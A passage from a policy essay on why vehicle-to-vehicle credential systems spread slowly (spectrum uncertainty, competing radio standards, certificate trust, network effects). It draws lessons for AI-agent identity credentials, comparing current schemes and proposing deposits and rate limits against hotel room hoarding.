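Several companies already compete to issue the certificates. CV PFS, a research program that state transportation agencies fund jointly, listed Integrity Security Services and the Hungarian company Microsec as providers in 2022. BlackBerry has its own certificate policy, and AUTOCRYPT (2026) has published a statement of how it runs its service. A separate company, SCMS Manager LLC, develops security standards for devices and certificate providers and is supposed to enforce them. State agencies can join free as non-voting observers.

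As of July 2025, according to 5GAA, North America had no commonly accepted certificate policy, a set of rules for how providers check applicants, protect keys and submit to audits. If two cars get their certificates from providers whose root authorities don't trust each other, each car will ignore the other's warnings. 5GAA has drafted a common policy under which any three of five electors could approve the list of trusted roots. The draft also lets one organization fill several roles unless a rule forbids it, so the rules would have to forbid combinations of roles that let a provider link a car's certificates.

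The federal targets give two providers until 2028 just to demonstrate that their certificates work together. In the *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 5GAA's chairman still counted credential management among the obstacles to a full rollout.

### Europe and China

Europe has more equipped cars, largely because of Volkswagen, which put DSRC radios in the Golf from 2019 and estimated that it had produced over two million equipped cars for the European Union by 2022. The European Commission also wrote a central certificate policy, so an independent auditor can check a provider against known rules. TÜV NORD's *Customer list Trust Service Provider according to C-ITS Certificate Policy* includes Volkswagen and Integrity Security Services, which also operates in America.

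China chose C-V2X and had planned to put it in half of its new vehicles by 2025. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) puts C-V2X at 57% of V2X units shipped for vehicles in 2022 and 82% in 2025, as China overtook Europe. Safety ratings may now partly substitute for a mandate. According to 5GAA, China's rating program is exploring V2X warnings for 2027, and Europe's is considering V2X for 2029.

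### Which causes mattered most

The best evidence suggests that uncertainty over the radio band slowed deployment. GAO questioned 23 carmakers, suppliers, transportation agencies and other groups, and 20 agreed that past actions by the FCC and the Department of Transportation had helped to limit investment. These groups had an interest in blaming regulators, and GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent the whole industry. But companies' behavior fits what they said. Toyota paused its plans in 2019, citing possible interference and a possible loss of spectrum. General Motors built its last Cadillacs with the technology the same year and gave similar reasons. The threat of losing spectrum was enough to make both companies stop before the FCC took any away.

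The FCC could answer that the band had sat nearly empty for two decades. Department officials blamed much of that on the FCC's 2013 inquiry. The dates partly support both sides. Vehicle users had no workable access to the band until 2008, only five years before the inquiry put the band's future in doubt, but there was still no equipped car on the market by 2013.

After the loss, all 23 groups told GAO that the remaining 30 MHz couldn't hold every planned use. Department officials added that it left limited capacity for cars to receive new security certificates, so the privacy design needed spectrum too.

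Changing the radio standard from DSRC to C-V2X set back work that was nearly finished. Department officials told GAO that they had reached the last of five development phases with DSRC, but were back in the second with C-V2X in September 2022. Researchers at the University of Michigan estimated that converting Ann Arbor's equipped vehicles and roadside units would take at least two years and $14 million. A rival standard does not always prevent deployment, though. In July 2019 EU governments blocked a regulation that would have favored DSRC, but Volkswagen still launched its equipped Golf that year.

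Volkswagen's decision is also evidence that manufacturers can act without a mandate. An American mandate would still have made a very large difference, since NHTSA projected that it would put 16 million equipped vehicles on the road each year from 2023. Even the prospect of a mandate may have helped, as General Motors announced its equipped Cadillacs shortly after NHTSA's first notice in 2014.

The certificate system is a weaker explanation for the early delay. General Motors sold its Cadillacs without a common national policy, and NHTSA didn't mention certificates when it explained the withdrawal. Who owns the system and who pays for it become urgent questions once several carmakers use several providers, a stage America is now approaching. 5GAA presents the lack of a common policy as a barrier to deployment, but it was also promoting its own policy.

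Public worry about privacy probably did the least to slow deployment. NHTSA received 492 comments on the proposed mandate, according to its notice of withdrawal in the Federal Register (2023). More than 350 came from individuals, most of whom were concerned about privacy, cybersecurity or sensitivity to radio waves. Most of the 100 or so organizations supported a mandate. People who comment on a proposed regulation are rarely typical. When researchers let about 100 drivers at each of six sites try the technology in 2011 and 2012, about 90% said they would put it in their own cars. NHTSA said it withdrew the proposal because of the new radio standard and the changes to the band. Privacy objections might have caused more trouble if the designers had given every car a permanent number.

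### Why joining early brings so little

V2V has a further handicap that made all the others worse. A warning works only if both cars have the equipment. If a share p of cars is equipped, and they are spread evenly among the rest, the share of encounters in which both cars have it is

p × p = p²

Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication works only when both cars are equipped, so it covers 1% of encounters when 10% of cars have it and 25% when 50% do. If the equipped cars are divided equally between two incompatible radio standards, coverage halves, because cars can communicate only with others that use the same standard. With a share p of cars equipped, coverage falls from p² to 2 × (p/2)² = p²/2. The same loss occurs if the equipped cars all have the same kind of radio but half of them use a certificate provider that the other half doesn't trust.

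| Cars equipped | Encounters covered, one standard | Encounters covered, two equal and incompatible standards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 40.5% |

The United States has roughly 280 million vehicles. If 25,000 Cadillacs were spread evenly among them, about one encounter in 125 million would be between two of those Cadillacs. Under NHTSA's projection of 16 million equipped vehicles a year, equipping half of all vehicles would have taken almost nine years, even if nobody scrapped an equipped vehicle. V2V would then have covered a quarter of encounters, because both vehicles need it.

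A driver who buys the equipment when 10% of cars have it pays the full price for a tenth of the possible warnings. Her purchase also helps the equipped drivers she meets, but they don't pay her. A carmaker that expects its rivals to wait therefore has a good reason to wait too, especially if it doubts that vehicles will keep the radio band. In 2020 an association of carmakers offered to deploy five million radios by 2025 if the FCC kept the whole band for vehicles. Deploying together would have reduced each company's risk, although the offer was also a bargaining position.

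The calculation doesn't apply when one organization controls both ends of the connection. Utah's transit authority fitted radios to its buses and to traffic signals so that late buses could request longer green lights. Its buses' on-time rate rose from 88% to 94%, and this didn't depend on other drivers having radios. This helps explain why GAO found more American investment in roadside equipment than in cars.

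Volkswagen went ahead even though p was small. If two million of the European Union's roughly 250 million cars were equipped Volkswagens, only about one encounter in 16,000 would be between two of them. Volkswagen must have expected other benefits or been willing to wait, and it had less reason than General Motors to fear that a regulator would take the band away.

### Will agents take the same path?

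Most of the obstacles that slowed vehicle credentials don't apply to agents. Agents use ordinary internet connections, so they don't depend on radio spectrum that a regulator can reassign. They are also easier to update. An American car stays on the road for about 12 years on average, and changing its radio requires a visit to a workshop, whereas an operator can add a new kind of credential to all its agents in days. Software can also support several standards at once, so the Alder's booking system could accept three kinds of credential while the industry debated which was best.

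Verifiers also have more power, because a website can refuse a request that has no credential, whereas a car has to share the road with cars that have no radio. If a share p of agents have credentials and a share q of hotels check them, credentials cover p × q of their dealings, which is as discouraging as the figure for cars while both shares are small. But if one booking platform that handles 40% of a city's reservations started to require credentials from agents, q would reach 40% without any hotel acting on its own, and operators that want those rooms would adopt credentials within weeks. Google used the same kind of leverage in 2018, when Chrome began to label every unencrypted website "not secure".

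As with cars, though, competing groups are writing the standards. Supporting several message formats is fairly easy, but deciding which issuers to trust isn't. A traveler whose credential comes from an issuer the Alder doesn't list is in the same position as a driver whose certificate comes from the wrong provider. Even if credentials become common, agents might not accept one another's.

Fast adoption could also lock in a credential that protects privacy poorly. This risk did not arise with vehicle credentials, because American engineers had finished the privacy design of the SCMS before many cars depended on it. A large platform could make a simpler agent credential standard within months. If that credential contained a lasting identifier, changing it later would require every operator and every hotel to act, and by then some hotels would value the records it let them keep.

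### Who is adopting what

Several groups had published plans or working systems for agent identity by 2026. These plans and systems differ in whether a set of hotels could use the credentials to tell that separate inquiries came from the same traveler.

| Group | What it is doing | Timing | Protection against matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards agency | Exploring how organizations can identify and authorize their own agents | Concept paper in February 2026 | Not a main goal |
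| IETF, Web Bot Auth group | Letting operators sign their agents' web requests | Work began in 2025 | Good for customers of a large operator, poor for people who run their own agents |
| Privacy Pass and MoLE | Anonymous tokens and credentials | Basic tokens are a standard, but MoLE was a first draft in July 2026 | The main purpose |
| Decentralized Identity Foundation, KYA-OS | Letting services check an agent and whom it acts for ("know your agent") | In development | Depends on whether an agent uses a new identifier for each service |
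| FIDO Alliance, the group behind passkeys | Standards for agents that log in and pay for people | Work began in 2026 | Too early to say |
| Visa, Trusted Agent Protocol | Showing merchants that an agent is approved | Announced in October 2025 | Little, because it can help merchants recognize returning customers |

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along on the open web. An operator publishes its public keys at a known address and signs each request its agents send. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare and Amazon support the method. The signature identifies the responsible operator but needn't reveal anything about the customer. It therefore hides the traveler just as well as a workload certificate with a broad name does, unless she runs her own agent.

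Payment networks want to recognize people because a merchant that knows a customer has bought before is less likely to suspect fraud and can give her loyalty points. That suits a completed booking, for which she will give her name anyway, but it would be a poor model for inquiries. If the hotels adopted a payment credential for every message because it already worked, her questions about refrigerators and cancer clinics would carry the same lasting identifier as her purchases.

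The anonymous schemes are the least settled, so a hotel that wanted to require credentials in 2026 would have found it much easier to require a signed operator name than an unlinkable proof. It could reduce the harm by asking only for the operator's name and by giving people who run their own agents another way to get access.

### The agent that declares nothing

Every scheme in the table depends on the agent presenting a credential. Suppose the hoarder instead installs an agent in an ordinary web browser. The agent opens the Alder's booking page, fills in the form and clicks "reserve", using a real person's account and home internet connection. The Alder's server receives the same kind of request that a person's browser would send, with no agent credential to check or revoke.

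Honest users also have reasons to work this way. A browser agent can use any website without waiting for it to support A2A, and some sites block agents that identify themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for its user. Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself and looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a user's instructions has the same rights as the user. Few agents will identify themselves if doing so only gets them blocked.

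A voluntary scheme therefore works best when a credential brings some advantage, such as faster answers or an unpaid hold on a room. The scheme can sort the agents that want the advantage, but it can't catch the ones that would rather pass for people. Visitors without a credential should never get more generous limits than visitors with one. If the Alder let agents with credentials hold two rooms and let everyone else hold five, the hoarder could hold more rooms by not showing its credential.

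A law that made credentials compulsory for agents would mainly bind the operators willing to obey it. To catch the others, a website would have to tell agents from people, and it would make mistakes. If its detector mistook 1% of people for agents, it would turn away 10,000 of every million human visitors. The site could avoid guessing by making every visitor prove they were a person, but then everyone would need a credential even to read a hotel's prices, which would end anonymous browsing.

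Requiring credentials would also burden the smallest developers most. If an issuer's audit cost $20,000 a year, a company with a million customers would pay two cents per customer, while a developer with 40 customers would pay $500 per customer. Someone who runs an open model at home would have to pay for the whole audit herself or find an organization willing to vouch for her. A person with a good reason to hide, such as a woman looking for a room away from a violent partner, might not want to approach any issuer. Subsidized audits and several independent issuers would help, but each issuer could still refuse people.

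### Limiting the action instead

Hotels can avoid much of this by basing their rules on what a visitor does, so that they don't need to know whether the visitor is a person, a declared agent or an undeclared one. The Alder could answer questions about prices from anyone, with a cap on requests to protect its servers. It could require either a rate-limited anonymous credential or a $150 deposit to hold a room. Someone hoarding forty rooms through a browser would then have to put down $6,000, and would lose it when nobody arrived.

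A limit of one free room per account or per card wouldn't work as well, because the hoarder could open forty accounts or use disposable card numbers. Guests who can't afford a deposit could use the anonymous credential instead.

This approach suits harm that builds up through many small actions. It is much less effective against an agent that needs only one action, such as submitting a forged bank guarantee for a block of fifty rooms. For a request like that, the Alder could require either an operator it can contact or a guarantee it has confirmed with the bank, whether an agent or a person filled in the form. The requirement would not apply to a family asking about one night.
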